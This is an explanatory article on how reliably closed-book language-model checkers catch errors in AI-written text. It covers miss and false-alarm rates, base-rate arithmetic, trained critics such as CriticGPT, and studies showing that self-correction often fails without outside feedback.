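# How reliably AI checkers catch errors in AI-written text when they cannot look anything up

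## What a closed-book checker is and how its mistakes are counted

A closed-book checker is a language model that looks for mistakes in AI-written text using only the task, the text and what it retained from training. It cannot search the web, open a source, run code or consult an answer key. Developers use such checkers to check text before people read it, because language models produce fluent text that is sometimes false and human review is slow.

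Suppose a model writes a report on battery recycling and supports one claim with a journal article that does not exist, though its title and year are plausible. A second model, which cannot search, is told to find factual errors in the report. It corrects a unit, questions a vague sentence and approves the rest, so the report goes out with the invented article still cited.

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as first authors, came close to this case. Three language-model reviewers scored each of 253 complete submissions, and a separate program searched the web for every reference (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). The program flagged at least one reference in 142 of the papers. The organisers did not report how many of these the reviewers had noticed.

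*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether models notice faulty citations in short legal passages. Many of the passages contained faults, most of which the researchers had inserted. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5 found 58.2% of the faults, and only 36.9% of the passages it flagged were actually faulty. With access to a legal database and the web, it found 84.4%, and 40.8% of its flags were correct. A checker can therefore miss real faults or flag sound passages, and either percentage alone measures only one of these mistakes.

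### Writer and checker

The writer is the model that produced the text under review. Researchers often call it the "generator" or "solver". The checker, also called the "verifier", "critic" or "judge", is the language model that reviews the text and passes or flags it. When the same model does both jobs closed-book, the check is a self-check. It is still a self-check in a new conversation, because the model and its training are the same.

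*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the early work, splits the correction process into an initial response, feedback on it and a refinement. The checker supplies the feedback. A paper that reports only the quality of the final text therefore mixes how well the checker did with how well the writer made the repair. The survey also separates feedback that comes from the model alone, which it calls intrinsic, from feedback that draws on tools, retrieved documents or human answers.

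A checker can also be a larger or smaller model from the same family, and so the same developer, as the model that wrote the text. This case falls between a self-check and a check by a model from another family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared all three.

A checker still counts as closed-book if it can see the material that comes with the task. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The checker saw the image but had no reference answer or outside critic.

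### The usual forms of check

In the simplest form of closed-book checking, a user asks a model to write a text and then asks it in the same conversation whether the text is correct. The checker's input then includes the whole conversation, with the instructions, earlier drafts and any reasoning that led to the mistake. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tend to judge the same output more leniently in this setting than in a new conversation.

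To get a verdict in a fresh context, the operator copies the finished text into a new conversation without the earlier history. Song (2026) sets out a full procedure in *Cross-Context Review*. The user extracts the text from the session that produced it, discards that conversation, and gives the text to a new session with a standard prompt covering factual accuracy, internal consistency, fitness for the intended use, possible misreadings and missing material. The findings are then used to revise the text. In Song's small experiment, with 150 errors planted in 30 documents, the fresh session caught 27% of them and a single review in the original session caught 28%. Both rates are low, and the comparison between them is weak evidence because Song had to exclude one run whose records were unverifiable. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes mathematical proofs, reports a similar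 result. Flawed proofs got through when one session both wrote and checked them, and also when the same model checked them in a separate call.

In a written critique, the checker gives its reasons before its verdict. In the standard version, described by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Variation in Verification*, the checker receives a problem and a proposed solution, works through the solution in words, and ends with "Correct" or "Incorrect". Its catch rate depends on the model and the prompt together, and what the prompt tells it to look for can matter a great deal. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models notice a missing step in a chain of reasoning. With a generic prompt, the checker caught 31% of the omissions, and with a list of error types it caught 79%. In both cases it also flagged 20% of the sound chains. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, it caught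 90% but flagged half of the sound chains.

Another method breaks the text into separate questions. In Chain-of-Verification, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises, the model plans questions about its draft, answers them independently and then revises the draft. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses a version in which the model answers each question without seeing the response, then gives a verdict on the response based on those answers. For the battery report, one question might be who wrote the cited article. Because the checker answers without seeing the report, it cannot copy the name from it, but it may still invent the same one.

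In the last common form, the operator asks the model the same question several times and accepts an answer on which the samples agree, without having the model review any text. Kamoi and colleagues distinguish this from self-correction because it refines nothing and assumes that the model is right reasonably often. When that assumption fails, agreement means little. Liu and colleagues took 300 statements by older models about what a court case had decided and checked them against a legal database. The statements came from a dataset that counted a statement as sound if two samples agreed, and 115 of them had met that test. Only 42 of the 300 were correct, so at least 73 of the 115 were wrong. This is not an estimate of a typical rate, because the selection favoured statements on which the samples agreed and the cases were hard.

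### Four outcomes and two sets of names

To score a checker, researchers need a reference label for each item, which is a trusted verdict on whether the item is right. The checker never sees this label. An item may be a claim, a citation, a proof or a whole answer. Its errors may be planted, meaning researchers put them in on purpose, or natural, meaning the writer made them on its own. Researchers count the checker's mistakes the same way in both cases, but the type of error affects how far anyone can trust the resulting estimate.

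| | Checker passes it | Checker flags it |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is wrong** | missed error | caught error |
| **Item is correct** | correct pass | false alarm |

The miss rate is the share of wrong items that the checker passes, and the catch rate is one minus this. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a checker, since one that flags everything misses nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to doing this on one set of citations in *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), where it caught 99% of the fakes but also flagged 94% of the genuine ones. Overall accuracy combines the two kinds of mistake. *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 sorted 64.8% of citations correctly without search and 73.7% with it, but those two figures don't show whether the mistakes were fakes that it passed or genuine references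 that it flagged.

Papers name the four cells in opposite ways. Some researchers treat checking as detection, like a medical test, and call a flag "positive". For Shi and colleagues, a true positive is a fake citation that the checker flagged, and a false positive is a false alarm. Researchers who use a checker to select good answers, including Lu and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues, call acceptance "positive", so their false positive is a missed error. Jin and colleagues' average false positive rate of 71.0% therefore means that the models accepted 71% of wrong answers. A reader used to the medical convention would think the models had rejected 71% of right answers.

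| Quantity | Name if "positive" means accepted as correct | Name if "positive" means flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | false positive rate | false negative rate |
| Catch rate | true negative rate, specificity | true positive rate, recall, sensitivity |
| False alarm rate | false negative rate | false positive rate |
| Share of correct items that pass | true positive rate, recall, sensitivity | true negative rate, specificity |

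"Specificity" is the easiest of these terms to misread, because it is the probability that the judge recognises an incorrect response (the catch rate) in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), but the share of correct responses that the check leaves alone in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. It is safer to check which items a rate is calculated over and which verdict it counts. For example, *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, reports a true positive rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of 92.86% on its own answers and 85.09% on GPT-5's. Acceptance counts as "positive" there, so the false alarm rates are about 7% and 15%, and neither rate measures missed errors.

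### From error rates to what the reader receives

The miss rate is the share of errors the checker fails to catch. A reader of a passed text wants to know how much of it is still wrong, which also depends on how much was wrong before the check.

Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. The share that is wrong, 10%, is the base rate. If the checker has a miss rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%, it passes 40 of the wrong claims and flags 60. It also flags 90 of the 900 correct claims and passes 810. The reader receives the 850 passed claims, 40 of which are wrong, so the residual error rate is 4.7% (40/850). Whoever reviews the flags has 150 claims to check, 60 of which (40%) are wrong. This checker misses 40% of errors, but about 95% of the claims it passes are correct.

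In general, with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*:

$$\text{residual error rate} = \frac{bm}{bm + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

$$\text{precision of flags} = \frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

The denominator of the first formula is the share of all items that pass. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) derives the same quantity to show that the pass share is a poor estimate of quality. In the example, 85% of claims pass although 90% are correct. If only half the claims were correct, 65% would pass.

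Here is the same checker at other base rates, again for 1,000 claims.

| Wrong before checking | Errors that pass | Residual error rate | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.4% | 6 of 105 (6%) |
| 50 | 20 | 2.3% | 30 of 125 (24%) |
| 100 | 40 | 4.7% | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| 250 | 100 | 12.9% | 150 of 225 (67%) |
| 500 | 200 | 30.8% | 300 of 350 (86%) |

As the writer makes fewer errors, less of the text that the checker passes is wrong, but a larger share of its flags are false alarms. At a base rate of 1%, a person who checks the flags finds about seventeen false alarms for every real error, and may well stop checking. Base rates do vary this much. When Liu and colleagues had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents, about 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were to non-existent or mismatched cases, compared with 1.2% for the best GPT-4o release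 of 2024 and 6.6% for GPT-5.1.

The checker's effect is easier to see in odds. Among passed items, the odds that an item is wrong equal the original odds multiplied by *m*/(1−*f*). For the checker in the example, that factor is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, so it cuts the odds of error by a little more than half at any base rate. If *m* equals 1−*f*, the factor is one, and the checker does no better than flagging claims at random. This happens, for example, when it passes 90% of wrong claims and 90% of right ones. Lu and colleagues measure the benefit as verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share that were correct before checking. In the example, it is 95.3% minus 90%, or 5.3 points.

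Shi and colleagues show the effect of the base rate in practice. They ran the same models on two collections of citations, one with 41% fakes and one, from real manuscripts, with 14%. In both, Gemini 3 Pro caught 75% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine citations. Yet the share of its flagged citations that were fake fell from 79% to 46%, and the residual error rate, calculated from their counts, fell from 16.8% to 4.5%. (The researchers could not control when the commercial models searched, so these are not pure closed-book rates.) GPT-5.2 was less consistent, raising no false alarms in the first collection but flagging 48% of the genuine citations in the second. The formulas work with any rates, but a rate measured on one body of text may not apply to another.

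The residual error rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per document. If each claim that passes the checker has a 4.7% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a report with 20 such claims has about a 62% chance of containing at least one error.

The main question is then how low *m* can go without a rise in *f*, and researchers hold three broad views. The first is that judging an answer is easier than producing one, just as multiplying two primes is easier than factoring their product, so a model can catch many errors that it or another model would make. The second is that a self-check mostly repeats the judgement that produced the error, because the training that led the model to write a false claim also leads it to accept that claim when checking. The third is that a closed-book checker can catch errors that the text itself or the checker's own knowledge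 would expose, but tends to miss those that only an outside source could reveal.

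## The view that checking is easier than writing

Researchers who expect a lot from AI checkers start from the idea that checking an answer can take less work than finding it. Suppose someone must write 8,051 as the product of two smaller whole numbers. The obvious method is to divide by each prime in turn, and the first to divide exactly is 83, on the twenty-third attempt. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. A wrong answer can take even less work to reject. For example, 79 × 103 ends in 7, because 9 × 3 is 27, so it cannot equal 8,051. The difference in work grows with the size of the number, since two more digits make the search roughly ten times as long but add only a little to the multiplication.

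The same thing can happen with a language model. A model that has to name the factors immediately may give a pair that looks about right but is wrong. If it can multiply reliably, it will find the error when asked to multiply the pair. It can catch a mistake it couldn't avoid, without having learned anything in between, because multiplying is easier than factoring.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) argues that "recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them", in response to the doubt that a model able to understand a flaw could perhaps have avoided it. The paper compares this with a result from complexity theory. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution that fast. Every problem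 in P is also in NP, so by this measure checking is never harder than solving. The hope for AI checkers resembles a stronger claim, the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve.

One test task, 3-SAT, shows where the checker's advantage comes from. The writer receives a long list of conditions, each of the form "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and must choose values that satisfy all of them. A change that repairs one condition may break another. To reject an answer, the checker only has to find one condition that fails. Similarly, the writer of a proof or calculation must get every step right, while the checker can reject it after finding one wrong step. The checker also has the finished text, whereas the writer had to commit to the opening before the rest existed.

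The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. If the gap is large, a model should catch many errors even when it checks its own writing.

### OpenAI's trained critics

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them, so that the checker would have no knowledge the writer lacked. Each summary covered a single aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story, and the checker had access to the passage. In one example, a summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected it to a video game.

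The main experiment tested whether these critiques helped people. Some labellers wrote deliberately misleading summaries, usually with one planted flaw, and others reviewed them. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they also saw eight critiques from the model. The labellers who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the help did not make reviewers much less accurate. The 45% is the catch rate of a person and a model together, so the model's own rate could be higher or lower.

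Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between checking and writing by having a model write two answers to the same question, then choosing between them using the model's own judgement of whether each contained a flaw. The chosen answers were better than the model's average answer, except on tasks the model could not do at all. This is evidence of a real gap, but choosing the better of two answers is easier than deciding whether to release one, since a checker may rank two wrong answers correctly and still pass both.

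The researchers also found that, on summaries and 3-SAT, a model's yes-or-no judgements picked out good answers better than its written critiques did. This suggests that the models sometimes detected a poor answer without being able to say what was wrong with it. On addition and reading comprehension, the critiques did better.

Two years later another OpenAI team applied the idea to computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write code reviews. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, planted subtle bugs in it, and described each bug as if they had found it in review. The team also asked them to confirm that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which kept the bugs from being too obvious. The same contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code.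 A separate model learned to predict their rankings, and the team used its scores to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning.

Planting the bugs gave the raters specific errors to look for. Without a known bug, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code also did far worse in the team's automated tests.

On new code with planted bugs, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than paid human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues show the shares in a bar chart but don't print the figures. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example. They could run the code and consult manuals, which the models could not. The researchers attribute the reviewers' lower score mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular libraries and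 the difficulty of the bugs. The result is impressive for a closed-book checker, but it compares the checker with people, and people had planted the bugs, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 finds bugs more easily than it avoids them.

The team also tested natural errors, using code in which a human rater had already found a clear fault. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human reviewer's in 63% of comparisons. (OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also reports 63%, but for CriticGPT against ChatGPT.) The raters were comparing whole critiques, so their preferences don't show how often CriticGPT caught the bugs. And because a person had already found all of these bugs, the test could not include bugs that people overlook.

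Another experiment looked for overlooked errors by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless", most of which were not code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using its critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT's flags therefore led people to errors that others had missed, although some of the difference may come from confident critiques persuading reviewers. The miss rate is unknown because the experiment did not establish how many errors remained in the answers CriticGPT didn't flag.

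CriticGPT's main drawback was that it reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers, though less often than ChatGPT. The models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that generates many candidate critiques and selects one by its predicted rating plus an adjustable bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus gives a more thorough critique with more false alarms. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

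### Confidence signals inside the model

The OpenAI experiments show that critics can find errors, but they don't explain how a model could reject an answer it has just chosen. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, using short factual questions, where there is no chain of reasoning to recheck.

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words. If those probabilities were its only measure of confidence, a model that always took the most probable word would have no grounds for rejecting its answer later, because the answer would still be its favourite. To detect an error, it needs a second evaluation that is at least partly independent of the first. Kumaran and colleagues compare the two with recall and recognition in human memory. A person who cannot recall a country's capital may still recognise that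 a suggested city is wrong. (Models also seem to learn to recognise facts before they can recall them.)

They had Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, answer 7,227 trivia questions without explanation, then showed it each answer and asked for a one-letter verdict. The model had answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It passed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, for a catch rate of 32% and a false alarm rate of 2%. By the formula in the previous section, this self-check on bare facts yields a small improvement, lowering the share of wrong answers from 24.5% overall to 18.4% among those that pass.

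The researchers then looked inside the model for the source of its verdict. They recorded its internal activity at the line break straight after the answer, before the model had processed the request to verify. A simple classifier used this activity to predict which wrong answers the model would later flag. Given one error that the model later flagged and one that it passed, the classifier ranked them correctly about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's stated confidence and word probabilities together reached about 72%, and the word probabilities alone were close to guessing.

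Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether this activity affects the verdict. When they scrambled the model's representation of the answer, the model lost its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone brought back about three quarters of that ability.

These results support the claim that checking an answer involves more than repeating the choice that produced it. But the classifier predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer is true. When the internal evaluation of a wrong answer is favourable, the model marks it correct.

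How often that happened depended on how plausible the wrong answer was. For 1,929 of the questions, GPT-4o supplied three wrong answers each, and Gemma judged all three along with its own answer.

| Wrong answer shown to the model | Share passed |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 59% |
| A plausible alternative | 31% |
| On the right topic but clearly wrong | 11% |
| From an unrelated field | 2% |

The model passed at least 97% of correct answers throughout, so it had not simply become stricter. The three supplied answers came with the same questions, so differences in plausibility probably explain the fall from 31% to 2%. The difference between 59% and 31% is harder to interpret. The model's own errors occur only on questions it got wrong, while it saw the supplied errors on every question, including the majority it could answer. Some of that difference may therefore reflect what the model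 knew about the question.

### Finding the faulty step

A checker has more to examine in a piece of reasoning than in a bare fact, because it can check each step. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, eight open-weight models solved problems in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning, writing one step per paragraph. If a check rejected the answer, the model named the first faulty step, discarded that step and everything after it, and continued from the remaining steps.

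In one example, a model gave the wrong distance between two parallel lines. It first marked step 4 as the error, rewrote the solution from that point, and reached another wrong answer. It then marked step 3, where it had chosen the wrong method, and this time reached the correct answer, 7.

In this part of the study, an answer key showed the models which answers were wrong. They restarted from a point before any error in about 66% of cases when the steps were numbered, and in 48% when they had to quote the faulty passage from continuous text. The reference for where each error began was the combined verdict of three Claude models, not a human annotation. Restarting from an error-free point made a correct answer 2.7 times as likely, and the whole procedure raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of that gain comes from the answer key, which allowed the models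 to keep trying until an attempt succeeded.

Without the key, the models first had to notice that something was wrong. They caught 55% of their wrong answers when they reviewed the full answer and 59% when they used separate questions, as in Chain-of-Verification. Both methods had a false alarm rate of 11%, so either one cut the odds of error among passed answers roughly in half. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely, as these four show.

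| Model | Full answer in view: caught / false alarms | Separate questions: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 77% / 57% | 54% / 24% |
| Llama 8B | 59% / 23% | 76% / 32% |
| Qwen 14B | 21% / 3% | 52% / 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88% / 8% | 85% / 4% |

For Llama 8B and Qwen 14B, separate questions caught more errors but raised more false alarms. The answers that passed were still less likely to be wrong than before. With Qwen 14B, passing the check multiplied the odds of error by 0.53, down from 0.81. However, whoever handles the flagged answers has more false alarms to deal with. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a high catch rate and few false alarms in both versions, so the trade-off is more severe for some models than for others.

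When the models checked and corrected the same answers repeatedly, their catch rate rose over successive rounds, but they recognised fewer and fewer of the correct answers still under review. This decline is partly a selection effect, because answers that pass leave the process, while a correct answer that the checker wrongly flags is likely to come up again. Across all rounds, the models caught about 76% of wrong answers and flagged about 25% of correct ones. These false alarms did damage because each one could lead a model to rewrite a correct solution. The procedure corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at the start and spoiled 3.9% of those that were right.

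### Where no quick test exists

Critics of this view object that checking is easy only when a quick test can settle the matter. Multiplying two proposed factors shows whether they are right, but no calculation on the battery report's text can show whether a journal published the article that the report cites. A closed-book checker has to know the article or the journal well enough to tell, and the writer invented the reference because it lacked that knowledge.

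Saunders and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their example is a plan to solve climate change. To judge it, a checker would have to answer difficult economic questions, some of which would depend on climate forecasts.

McAleese and colleagues found the same difficulty with code, even though code usually has a decisive test. They gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard competition problems, one correct and one faulty, and twenty minutes to decide which was correct without running them. Critiques from an early GPT-4 critic did not significantly help. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce each correct solution and the critic had only one attempt at each review.

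Defenders of the view reply that a checker can often do without a complete test. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that writing a correct change to a program may require a wide search, while refuting a faulty one usually takes a few well-chosen guesses about what could break. Their reviewer uses the same underlying OpenAI model as the writer, and it found a large share of known serious faults with a small fraction of the computation spent on writing the code. In use, it commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by the model, and the author altered the code in response to 46% of those comments. Kumaran and colleagues' results also support the view, since Gemma rejected about a third of its wrong trivia answers without any test available.

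The evidence from code is less convincing for closed-book checkers than for checkers that can look things up. The test included only faults that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it left out any that the earlier reviewer had missed. With less computation, performance also fell faster on code written by the model than on code written by people. Above all, the reviewer could search the whole codebase and run programs. Trębacz and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with only the proposed change in view, which is much closer to a closed-book check. It still found many serious faults, but it also raised many false alarms. With access to the codebase and the ability to run code, it found more of the serious faults and raised fewer false alarms.

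## The view that a self-check repeats the first judgement

The second view is that a self-check repeats the first judgement because it relies on the same information. A closed-book checker computes its verdict from the task, the text and its weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. In a self-check, the same weights also produced the text. The model that invented an article for the battery report has no more information about the journal on a second call. If a model learned the wrong year for a treaty, it writes that year, compares it with the same wrong year and approves it.

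Information theory gives this argument a precise form, the data-processing inequality. In the words of *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data." Let *X* be the fact in question, such as whether the journal published the article. Let *W* be the weights, *Q* the task, *T* the text and *V* the verdict. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *B*) measures how much knowing *B* reduces uncertainty about *A*. For a self-check,

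$$I(X;V) \le I(X;\,W,Q,T) = I(X;\,W,Q)$$

The inequality holds because the checker computes *V* from *W*, *Q* and *T* alone. The equality holds because the writer computed *T* from *W* and *Q*, plus random word choices unrelated to the journal. Neither writing nor checking adds information about *X*. If a different model wrote the text, the equality can fail, because the text may contain facts that the writer learned and the checker did not.

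The bound would hold even if the checker did not favour its own writing. Whether a checker is more likely to accept a wrong answer because it produced that answer itself (the own-error effect) is therefore a separate question.

### Why a second pass can still help

The inequality limits what a checker can know, but a first answer may fall well short of that limit. For example, a model may first name the wrong factors of 8,051, even though the number itself contains all the information needed to find the right ones. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to an observer with limited computing power. By this measure, computation can create information, which is impossible under the standard measure.

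*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to text. A model writes one word at a time. It can easily compute the probability of a finished response, but finding the most probable response can be computationally intractable. The researchers therefore had each of seven models draw 50 responses to each question and kept the one that the model rated most probable. Across six tasks, this often beat the usual method of taking the most probable word at each step. The gain came from knowledge that the models already had but did not use in their ordinary answers.

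Models may also leave some of their knowledge unused when they answer simple factual questions. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared how well three models' outputs and internal activity ranked answers to such questions. The internal scores reflected more knowledge, with an average relative gap of 40%. However, a checker's verdict is also an output, so asking a model to check its answer may not use that extra knowledge either.

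How much a self-check adds therefore depends on how much the first answer left unused, and only experiments can settle that.

### The experiments that changed opinion

In early 2023, several papers reported large gains from having a model criticise and revise its own answers. That October, Huang, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois re-examined these results in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked why a model that can correct an answer doesn't give the correct one to begin with.

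The experiments used four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, and Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts, here without access to documents). Each model answered, then reviewed its answer and answered again based on the review, for up to two rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo was tested on the full test sets, and the others on samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA.

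| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
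| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | not tested |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |
| Llama-2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

After two rounds, accuracy was lower in every row. With GPT-4-Turbo the drop is only two or three questions out of 200, so those rows are stronger evidence that there is no large gain than that there is a real loss. GPT-3.5's accuracy collapsed on CommonSenseQA partly because of the prompt, which included the instruction to "find problems with your answer" and so implied that there were some. But Llama-2's accuracy fell nearly as far with a prompt stating that the answer might be correct or incorrect. Other wordings changed the size of the losses, but none produced a gain.

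The last column shows where the earlier gains came from. In those experiments, a program checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the revision once the answer was right. The model therefore could not change a correct answer to a wrong one, and it could infer from each further round that its last answer was wrong. Using the key this way can help even a model that cannot find errors. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that starts at 75.8% and picks another option at random after each wrong answer would reach about 88% in two rounds. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%. By the same calculation, GPT-4 would have reached 91% by guessing, but it scored only 85.5%.

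Huang and colleagues found two other sources of apparent gains, one of which was a weak first prompt. Self-Refine, a 2023 method, has a model repeatedly criticise and rewrite its draft. In one of its tests, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback stage made clear that all of them had to appear. When Huang and colleagues put this requirement in the first prompt, the first drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, more than the 67.0% that Self-Refine had reported after correction. Applying the correction to these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

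A model that answers, reviews and revises uses several times as much computation as a model that answers once, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same number of responses. One study made this comparison for multi-agent debate, in which copies of one model read and revise each other's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time. Debate using nine responses reached 83.0%, and a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

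That last result is also evidence against the strictest reading of the information argument. Voting raised accuracy by 11.5 points without any outside source, so GPT-3.5 could do considerably better than its first answers showed. Repeating the question and voting on the answers recovered more of that ability than critique did.

### Fair and unfair tests

Kamoi and colleagues turned these objections into a general standard in their June 2024 survey. They call a set-up unrealistic if it uses information that nobody would have in practice, such as an answer key. They call a realistic set-up fair if the first response is the best the system could produce with the information available to the corrector, and unfair if the first attempt had a handicap that the correction then removed.

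By this standard, many of the positive results came from unrealistic or unfair tests. Reflexion, another 2023 method, told the model whether its answers matched the answer key. For some tasks, Self-Refine gave the writer worked examples with wrong labels and the corrector proper ones. Studies of toxic language asked for harmless text only at the correction stage. A system that searches the web only when correcting may produce better final text than other methods, but it is also an unfair test of correction, because it could have searched before writing.

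The survey reached a separate conclusion for each source of feedback:

- For feedback that a model produces when prompted to review its own work, no major study had shown an improvement under fair conditions on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.
- Correction works when reliable feedback comes from outside, for example from running the code.
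- Correction also works after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular job. Many of the successful studies had used more than 100,000 training examples of feedback.

Kamoi and colleagues attributed the difficulty to poor feedback, since models could usually fix an error once a reliable source had pointed it out. They therefore rejected the claim by Saunders and colleagues that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, at least for most tasks. They also noted that the studies with negative results had mostly used simple review prompts, so better prompts might improve the results. Their survey covers work up to May 2024, before developers released reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought and often recheck them before answering.

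### Later tests of a second pass

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares correction methods on seven sets of about 100 questions each. Results for the closed-book methods, averaged over the models, varied widely. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%, and Chain-of-Verification raised it to 37.4%. On GSM8K, Reflexion without outside tools lowered accuracy by 18.8 points.

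The large gains on GPQA are doubtful. Its questions normally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The starting accuracy was only 18.6%, which suggests that the first prompt or the scoring understated what the models knew. On GSM8K, Chain-of-Verification added 5.8 points and Self-Refine added 5.3, but asking the model to reason step by step in its first answer added 5.5 without any check.

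Tie and colleagues also measured how often Chain-of-Verification helped and harmed Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of the harder tests. It repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the starting accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the formula. With starting accuracy *a*, recovery rate *r* (the share of wrong answers that revision repairs) and harm rate *h* (the share of right answers that it spoils),

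$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

At Claude's rates, revision leaves accuracy unchanged when a model starts at about 84%. It would raise accuracy by about 12 points for a model that starts at 60% and lower it by about 5 points for one that starts at 95%. The two rates would vary somewhat across models and tests, but the formula shows why a stronger writer needs a much more careful checker.

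Zhang applied this accounting to 29 open-weight models on three tests: GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, corrected 122 wrong BoolQ answers but changed 159 right ones to wrong. When 11 models revised the same BoolQ answers under five different instructions, average accuracy fell with all five. It fell least with a mild instruction to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it.

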